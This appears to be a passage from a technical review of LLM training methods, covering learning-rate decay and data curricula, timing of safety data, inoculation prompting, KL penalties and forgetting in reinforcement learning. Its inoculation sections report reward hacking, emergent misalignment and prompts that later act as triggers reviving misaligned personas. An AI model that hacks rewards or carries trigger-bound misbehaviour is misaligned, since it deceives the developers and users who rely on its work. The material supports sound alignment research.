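Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this conflict by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. They scored each document for quality and compared shuffled data with data sorted from worst to best. At a constant learning rate, sorting gave a much lower loss on high-quality text than shuffling. Most of this advantage disappeared with a standard schedule that lowers the rate near the end of training, and longer or steeper decay reduced it further.

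Their explanation follows from the SGD update. After T steps, the weights are

w(T) = w(0) − Σₜ η(t) · g(t),

where η(t) is the learning rate and g(t) is the parameter gradient at step t. The learning rate therefore acts as a weight on each example. In these experiments it fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the last and best documents counted about 300 times less than those at the peak. Adam rescales the gradients, but the learning rate still largely determines the size of its updates.

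Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the learning rate constant and averaging the weights of the last six saved versions of the model, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. Models trained on sorted data then averaged 50.95 across eight benchmarks, compared with 49.94 for shuffled data. The best standard recipe, shuffled data with a late decay of the learning rate, scored 50.56, so the net gain was only 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.2 points in a setting with a large corpus of average quality and a small one of high quality.

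The conflict also affects how to schedule a fixed amount of special data. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs on this problem. In the main experiments, a model with 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10% to 48% were mathematics. The researchers either placed all the mathematics at the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

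When the learning rate fell throughout the second phase, early mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics. At a constant rate, saving all the mathematics for the end was better. A rough calculation shows why. If γ(t) is the share of mathematics in the batch at step t, the total learning rate applied to mathematics is

R = Σₜ η(t) · γ(t).

Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the data and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If all the mathematics comes in the last 10% of steps, the average learning rate on it is 5% of the peak. If the mathematics is spread evenly, the average is 50%, so R is ten times larger. With a constant learning rate, R is the same in both cases, and placing the mathematics late works better because later updates on it remove more of the accumulated noise.

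Results were best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics was introduced and fell only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay covered the last 10% to 40% of the period when the model received the special data. "Best" here mainly means the lowest loss on that data. When the learning rate was constant or began to fall only as the mathematics was introduced, schedules that lowered the loss on mathematics usually raised the loss on web text.

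Some developers introduce better data when the learning rate starts to decay. *MiniLingua* (2025), a small model for European languages, received 30% high-quality data in the last 10% of pretraining while its learning rate fell to zero. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared this recipe with three alternatives. Extra curated data in the last 10% improved the benchmark score when the learning rate stayed constant until then, and that run scored highest, at 38.10. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, the same data slightly reduced the score.

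Developers can also measure where data have the most lasting effect. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a test that measures the finished model's loss on each of its training batches, in their original order. The loss is lowest on the batches the model has retained best. When the researchers retrained models with high-quality data in different tenths of the run, placing the data where this loss had been lowest worked best. That point can come well before the end of the run if the learning rate drops in steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found a similar low point slightly before the end when the learning rate falls linearly to zero.

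### Problem difficulty in reinforcement learning

Difficulty has a more direct effect in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes no gradient from the reward.

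Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p and writes four answers. The chance that all four receive the same reward is

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴.

This is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and about 81% when p is 0.95 or 0.05. A batch of problems that are too easy or too hard therefore wastes most of its compute.

The right difficulty changes as the model improves. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 grade-school mathematics problems through a GRPO run, because scores computed before training can go out of date. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) describes methods that adjust the choice of problems during training. AdaRFT raises or lowers a target difficulty according to recent rewards, and DUMP samples more from datasets where answers differ more from their group's average.

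An explicit order may sometimes be unnecessary. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studied a small transformer trained on problems of mixed difficulty. When the difficulties formed a smooth range, the model learned the easier problems first and then slightly harder ones, without any schedule. Large gaps in difficulty caused long plateaus.

A curriculum can also vary how many tokens a model may use for reasoning, rather than the problems. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) started with a generous token budget and tightened it during training. Every run had the same initial and final budgets, but the results depended on how fast the budget was tightened. The slowest schedule reached 86.8% on grade-school problems but only 9.8% on a harder set, where faster schedules did better.

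### When to introduce safety data

Order may also affect which behaviours survive later training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data to three of the models, one at the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%, and used only harmless text before that point. The fourth model trained on harmless text throughout.

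The safety data came from harmful web pages. A language model rewrote some of them to explain the dangers and turned the worst into harmful requests followed by refusals. In one set of runs, the researchers also inserted a special tag throughout harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag. SafeBeam, a safer way to generate text, uses these predictions. It keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

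With ordinary sampling, the models that received safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and the model trained only on harmless text was the most likely. With SafeBeam, introducing the safety data at the start worked best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. Classifiers applied to the models' activations also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when the safety data came earlier.

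Sam and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for one pass on grade-school mathematics, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Under ordinary sampling, the model given safety data from the 20% point remained the safest. They describe starting at either 0% or 20% as beneficial, so a short delay is probably only slightly better than none. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was again best.

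They suggest that a model integrates safety data more deeply once it has formed stable representations of language, but they did not test this explanation. An earlier start also gave the model more safety data in total. Quantity alone cannot explain the results under ordinary sampling, because the model with the most safety data was not the safest. Starting later also lowered accuracy on trivia questions, from 12.7% with a start at 0% to 10.0% at 20% and 5.8% at 60%. All the models used the same learning-rate schedule, and a different one might change the best starting point.

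The best time to start also depends on the intervention. Rathi and Radford's loss mask lost most of its effect when it started late, but Glarou and Jaggi found that active suppression of medical knowledge resisted fine-tuning better when it started later.

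## Data: adding instructions that explain unwanted behaviour

Developers can also change the prompts in the training data and leave the answers unchanged. In the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned, because the prompts asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting builds on this observation. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same answers, and removes the instruction after training.

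Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the idea in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

### A training item

In one of Wichers and colleagues' datasets, each prompt describes a coding problem and includes one test case, and each answer just returns the correct output for that test case. If the problem is to find the largest number in a list and the test case uses the list 4, 9, 2, the answer is a function that always returns 9. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task.

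Inoculation changes the training as follows:

1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. Insert it into every training prompt and leave the answers alone.
3. Fine-tune with the usual next-token loss.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model on new problems.

If the method works, the model in step 4 writes a function that finds the largest number in any list.

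### Why less is left to learn

If the network gives a token probability p, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's raw score (its value before conversion to a probability) is p − 1. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the derivative changes from −0.99 to −0.1, so the pressure to make the token more likely falls to about a tenth.

In the three-weight model, we can represent the instruction as adding s to output 2 (pirate speech) during training. Output 2 is then b + c + s, and training stops when b + c = 1 − s. If s is 1, b and c never move, while a still rises to 1. When the instruction is removed, the model does arithmetic without pirate speech. Training with a weaker instruction (s = 0.6) leaves pirate speech at 0.4, and training with a stronger one (s = 1.5) lowers it to −0.5.

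Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula for the general case. T* is the level of a trait in the training answers, and Tₛ is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. Training with the instruction changes the trait in ordinary use by

k · (T* − Tₛ),

where k is the share of the learning that carries over to prompts without the instruction. A good instruction therefore raises the unwanted trait to T* and leaves the wanted trait where it was. Bhalla and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training on a reward: if the instruction already accounts for a trait, the weights learn only the rest of the reward.

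In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers's project writes that the method was originally meant to make the instructions match the behaviour, so that a model that cheated would still be doing as it was told. The member now thinks the method works by prompting the model for worse behaviour than the training data contains, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

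Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested whether such instructions lower the loss. Their data paired ordinary questions with cruel and manipulative answers. Before training, prompts that asked for evil lowered the mean loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these answers from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83.

### Results in supervised fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues took grade-school mathematics problems, rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Without inoculation, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

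The same approach, using the single system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also protected the model, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

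Tan and colleagues also created an effective prompt from scratch. They taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob." inoculated it against Spanish. The equivalent prompt for Alice, a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

Inoculation may also help against subliminal learning. When Tan and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with GPT-4.1, the model named the owl as its favourite animal about 10% of the time before training and 25% after training on the numbers. Prompts that mentioned owls prevented the rise, even one that told the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that this training transmits a heightened tendency to produce the word "owl" rather than a liking for the animal.

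Wichers and colleagues compared inoculation with the simpler method of training as usual and then adding an instruction to behave well at test time. Inoculation generally did better, though not with every wording. With two of four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B wrote more correct solutions after training than before, even though every answer in the training data was a hack. Presumably it still learned Python syntax and instruction following from the hacked answers.

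They also tested whether instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training protect against it better after training. The last column shows the correlation between the two.

| Training data | Wanted behaviour | Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | Working code | Code that only passes the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews | Accurate sentiment scores | Higher scores for reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
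| Greatest-common-divisor problems | Correct calculation | Agreeing with users who are wrong | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Reddit arguments | Persuasive replies | Hostile replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

This gives developers an easy way to reject poor instructions before training, but it is imprecise. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against sycophancy than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

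One result doesn't fit the explanation. Before fine-tuning, none of the inoculation prompts made Qwen 2 7B hack its coding problems, yet training with them still reduced hacking. This version of the model had not previously been trained to follow instructions. It may have learned to follow the inoculation prompt early in fine-tuning, and from then on the prompt would have explained the hacks in the training data.

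### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an instruction that permits hacking can affect both the answers the model tries and what it learns from them. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors described models that learned to hack rewards in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the broader misalignment. The prompt can just state that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. They name only Anthropic as having used the method in production training.

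Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, notes that general prompts worked well at Anthropic, while supervised fine-tuning needed quite specific ones. He suspects the difference comes from who writes the answers. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it has just written under the same prompt. A general permission to cheat may be enough there, because the model writes each hack with that permission in its prompt. Fixed answers from elsewhere may contain a kind of cheating that a general prompt does little to make more likely.

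Ariana Azarbal and co-authors introduced a variant called recontextualisation in 2025. The model writes an answer y to an ordinary prompt x, and the reward function scores it. The developer then replaces x with a prompt x′ that asks for or permits the misbehaviour, and the update follows

A · ∇ log p(y | x′),

where A measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The permission is absent while the model writes, so it can't encourage extra hacking at that point. If a hack still earns a high reward, training reinforces it as a response to x′ rather than to x. According to Tan and colleagues, this can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. The drawback is that the model did not write y in response to x′, so the training is no longer on-policy. By Mallen's reasoning, recontextualisation should need specific prompts, as supervised fine-tuning does.

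### Does the prompt become a trigger?

The main objection is that the model may still learn the behaviour but tie it to the prompt. A model can do this with any fixed phrase. Suppose the three-weight model gains two weights that act only when a meaningless phrase is present, one adding to output 1 (arithmetic) and the other to output 2 (pirate speech). Training divides each output equally among the weights that contribute to it. Without the phrase, arithmetic then drops to 0.5 and pirate speech to 0.67, so the phrase has weakened the wanted behaviour more than the unwanted one.

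In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on Tan's paper, looked for this effect in seven experimental setups modelled on those of Tan and Wichers. They trained some models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In most setups, at least some of these prompts suppressed a trait that the data taught. But in the Spanish and capitals experiment, irrelevant prompts made both habits generalise better.

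Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with many rewordings, which makes it harder to tie a behaviour to one phrase. When the extended three-weight model is trained on ten phrases in rotation, each with its own pair of weights, arithmetic without a phrase recovers to 0.91, but pirate speech rises to 0.95. In the real experiments too, rewording often helped the wanted trait generalise but weakened the protection, which disappeared in the insecure-code experiment.

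They identify another way to overestimate how well inoculation works. If the prompt describes everything the data teach, the model can already produce the answers and has almost nothing left to learn. A low level of the unwanted trait then shows only that training changed the model very little.

Their experiments used fairly weak models and a single training run per data point. They don't consider the earlier results invalid, and they think inoculation, when it works well, affects the unwanted trait more than the others.

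The formula's k can measure how much the learning depends on the prompt, since it would be close to 0 if the model showed what it learned only when given the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found values consistently close to 1 for eight traits in GPT-4.1 mini. In a similar experiment by Riché and Warncke with a Qwen2.5 model, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement, because Riché and Warncke used about six times as much training data and found that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more as the dataset grew.

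Dubiński and colleagues found stronger evidence of triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with harmless prompts. Telling the model to be "maximally truth-seeking" was enough to bring back misaligned answers. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, the data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the same formatting as the training data, the model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated this, but restoring the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100%. In some models, even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back. With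 a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording reactivated the persona.

The control experiment by Betley and colleagues has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code that users had asked for. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions were presented as material for a class, and almost never on the standard questions. GPT-4o showed little of this effect.

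On-policy training, which uses a model's own answers, reduces misalignment in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. With the inoculation prompt restored, about 12% of its replies to the test questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with about 22% after training on the other model's. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt triggered no misalignment in the version trained on its own answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way.

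Methods other than inoculation can also leave triggers. Dubiński and colleagues also diluted insecure code with harmless conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as Python strings. With any of these methods, developers need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on ordinary ones.

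Grant and colleagues offer a partial reply to the objection. If any fixed phrase could serve as a trigger, irrelevant prompts should protect as well as relevant ones. In their main experiment, models trained with random sentences kept 97% of the evil behaviour of an unprotected model, and models trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. However, changing the system prompt between training and testing removed most of the evil behaviour that remained after inoculation, and also reduced it in several models trained with irrelevant prompts. So the content of the instruction and the change of context both contribute, in proportions that vary with the setup.

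### The cost to wanted behaviour

Inoculation can also weaken traits that the developer wants to keep. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capital letters. Grant and colleagues measured a similar effect by writing their evil training answers in capitals. A model trained without inoculation learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% for a model inoculated with three prompts in rotation. A single fixed prompt protected better against evil but prevented most of the capitalisation.

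How much inoculation weakens the wanted trait also depends on how closely that trait is related to the unwanted one. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn playfulness without brevity, and inoculating against brevity worked almost perfectly. In another, they wanted empathy without playfulness. Inoculating against playfulness prevented it but also prevented the empathy, because a request for playful answers makes the model more empathetic and leaves less empathy to learn. Developers can check for this before training by measuring how much an instruction changes the wanted trait.

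Inoculation can also make a model more likely to misbehave when a prompt asks for it. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested, and they suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

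## Loss: penalties for moving away from a reference model

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to name the unwanted behaviour in advance. If they can't, they can still limit how far training moves the model from a frozen reference model they trust. The usual way is to add a KL penalty, which measures the difference between the two models' output probabilities. A penalty can also compare their weights or activations.

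### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over possible answers y, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)].

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero if P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value. If P gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37.

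In reinforcement learning, the usual penalised objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and the expectation E is over answers sampled from π. The constant β sets how much the reward must increase to offset the penalty for a given move away from the reference.

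Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer with a reward of 0, and 0.1 to an answer with a reward of 1. The reference model scores 0.1. A model that always gives the second answer gets a reward of 1 but a penalty of log 10, or 2.30, so it scores −1.30. The best model gives the second answer with a probability between 0.1 and 1.

### The optimum

There is an exact formula for the best distribution. Writing out the divergence turns the objective into

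J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

The product π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised.

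In the example, π* gives the second answer a probability of 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(1/β), which is 2.7, 7.4 and about 22,000 in the three cases.

An answer with probability 0 under the reference model stays at 0 whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly 0, but very rare answers are also hard to make likely. An answer with a probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 21 points higher than the others' to reach even odds at β = 1, and about 2.1 points higher at β = 0.1.

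### A Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the optimum is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A network may be unable to represent this distribution exactly, so the goal of training is to find the closest one it can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference.

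This reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without it, the objective is highest when all the probability is on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite cases from translation, summarisation and code generation in which models became repetitive or less fluent. Even a perfectly accurate reward would not prevent this, because the objective would still favour only the highest-scoring text or texts. With the penalty, other texts keep some probability in proportion to how likely they were under the reference model.

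Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also doesn't explain why the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence in earlier experiments with human feedback.

The penalty is also meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, but the evidence that it does so is weaker. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set limit. For the same divergence, the penalty raised the score on the imperfect reward but not on the true goal.

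### Wanted and unwanted changes

The three-weight model outputs numbers instead of probabilities, so we can use half the squared distance from the reference outputs as the penalty. (This is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with a variance of 1.) Both reference outputs are 0. With a penalty of strength 1, the loss is

½ [(a − 1)² + (b + c − 1)²] + ½ [a² + (b + c)²],

which is lowest when both outputs are 0.5. A strength of 4 gives 0.2 and 0.2. The penalty reduces arithmetic (output 1) and pirate speech (output 2) equally, because nothing in it specifies which change the developer wants.

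Penalising only output 2 would separate them. With a penalty of strength k, output 2 settles at 1/(1 + k), the same value it would reach with k counter-examples. The results match because the counter-examples had a target of 0, which is also the reference model's output, so a penalty of this kind acts like additional training data labelled by the reference model.

The same problem arises when a reward combines several traits. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as the sum of the logarithms of separate scores, one for each concept, such as helpfulness or a cheerful tone. If the concepts are statistically independent, the optimum is

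π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · Π cᵢ(y)^(1/β),

where cᵢ is the score for concept i. A change in β strengthens or weakens every concept at once. To remove one concept, u, Bhalla and colleagues subtract λ · sᵤ(y) from the reward, where sᵤ estimates log cᵤ. This requires the developer to identify and measure the unwanted trait.

### The two directions

The penalty KL(π‖π₀), called the reverse KL, averages over answers from the model in training. The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over answers from the reference model.

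The reverse KL becomes infinite if the trained model gives an answer that the reference model would never give. The forward KL becomes infinite if the trained model stops giving an answer that the reference model sometimes gives. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and training removes the second answer. The reverse KL is then only 0.11, while the forward KL is infinite. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is the reverse KL, so it is a weak safeguard against losing rare behaviours.

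The two directions also describe the training methods. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the key difference is which distribution supplies the samples. Supervised fine-tuning samples from the training data and minimises the forward KL from the data's distribution to the model. Reinforcement learning samples from the model and, when it includes the penalty, minimises the reverse KL from the model to π*.

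### Estimating the penalty

A language model can write far too many different answers for anyone to sum over them. Developers instead sample answers from the model in training and average

log π(y) − log π₀(y).

With enough samples, the average approaches KL(π‖π₀), but a single sample can give a negative value. At the optimum for β = 1 in the two-answer example, the first answer gives −0.16 and the second gives 0.84. Their average, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is 0.07.

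Korbak and colleagues show that this estimate can become part of the reward:

r′(y) = r(y) − β · [log π(y) − log π₀(y)].

At the optimum, r′ is the same for every answer (0.16 in the example), so no answer is better than average and training has nothing left to reinforce.

Supervised fine-tuning uses fixed answers, so developers can compute the divergence at each token from the two models' full probability distributions, without sampling. The loss becomes

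L = L(next token) + λ · KL.

Training with LoRA does not require storing a separate reference model, because an extra forward pass with the low-rank addition switched off gives the reference model's probabilities.

### The penalty in supervised fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this penalty as a defense against emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty of strength λ = 0.1. They measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the same domain as the training data.

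| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, with penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90% in every case and made incoherent answers much rarer. Misalignment within the domain fell by 31% to 62%. That drop is useful if the training data are harmful, but it also shows that the penalty makes the task harder to learn. Each figure comes from a single training run.

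The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, rose from 41.6% to 44.6%, but the penalty kept the model from learning an arithmetic task with redefined operators. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly interferes with tasks that require behaviour very different from the reference model's.

### Learning a narrow behaviour without the broad one

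A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. Soligo and co-authors (2026) used a KL penalty to produce this kind of narrow misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of the work, the penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

Soligo and co-authors conclude that general misalignment is easier to learn than the narrow kind. The general solution requires a smaller change in the weights and is more stable.

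The three-weight model shows why removing a penalty can have such a quick effect. Suppose a very strong penalty on output 2 has held the outputs at 1 and 0. If we then remove the penalty, output 2 rises to 0.2 after one step and 0.67 after five. The result from Soligo and co-authors is more surprising, because a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects, whereas the three-weight model is explicitly trained to produce pirate speech.

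Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution without using a penalty. None of their strong runs had both better alignment on general questions and a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with the claim that narrow solutions are hard to reach, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the cause of the broad generalisation is still contested.

A developer may therefore need to keep the penalty in place during any later fine-tuning on similar data, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

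### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model close to the reference model even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. When both methods performed equally well on a new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

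To illustrate the proposed reason, suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the last two are correct. Reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, so it moves the model towards probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, which keep the correct answers in their old proportions. The reverse KL from the starting model is then 0.92. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the third answer moves the model towards 0, 0 and 1, where the reverse KL is 2.30. Both resulting models always answer correctly, but the supervised one is much further from the starting model.

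Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards of 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient methods (the family that includes GRPO) converge to the fully correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the starting distribution. That distribution is also the limit of π* as β approaches 0. One condition is that the set of possible distributions is convex, which may not be true of a neural network, so the proof doesn't settle what happens in large models.

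To find out what predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it only on the digits. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and the reverse KL explained 93%. Measures of change in the weights or activations explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

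Supervised training on digit labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the distribution it leads to.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. On an arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised accuracy on the game by 60.4 points with no drop on the other tasks. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.05 to GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following.

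Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, the answers a model writes during its own training. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only once, before training, were not enough. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting.

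Reinforcement learning preserves more old knowledge even though minimising the reverse KL lets a model concentrate on a few answers. Chen and colleagues studied this with simple bell-shaped distributions, in which one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model had only one peak, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL, because the peak had to move. When the model had two, reverse KL moved the second and left the first almost unchanged, while forward KL took probability from the first to cover the new task. A large language model is probably closer to the second case.

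### When reinforcement learning still forgets

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy after all five tasks |
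|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the amount was substantial. Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty slows learning without reliably reducing forgetting. The penalty does reduce forgetting in this table, from 10.8 points to 6.5, but they found no consistent gain in final accuracy across the three model sizes they tested.

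They trace the problem to where developers measure the divergence. The penalty uses prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on earlier tasks. They prove that the change in expected reward on an old task is at most

B · √(H/2 · D),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token on that task. The bound is loose. With a reward between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 500 tokens, a divergence of just 0.001 per token still allows accuracy to fall by 50 points. But it identifies the right prompts to measure.

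In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the new task alone. According to Luo and colleagues, this works only if the new and old tasks are similar enough. The two results are compatible if Shenfeld and colleagues' tasks met that condition, though neither experiment tests this directly.

### Why some recipes drop the penalty

Luo and colleagues cite DAPO and GSPO, two 2025 recipes for training reasoning models, as methods that remove the KL term so that the model can learn more. Other experiments also suggest that the term can reduce how much a model improves. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1.

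The closed-form optimum offers an explanation. Long, careful solutions may be rare under the reference model, and a larger β makes it harder for training to raise their probability. The penalty also requires an extra forward pass through the reference model for every answer.

There is probably less reason to keep the penalty when training on mathematics than when training on human preferences, because a program that compares a final answer with the known solution is harder to exploit than a learned model of what people like. The penalty also adds less protection if reinforcement learning already stays close to its starting point, as *RL's Razor* suggests. Many methods also limit how far the model moves in each step (a trust region), but this doesn't keep it close to the original reference model.

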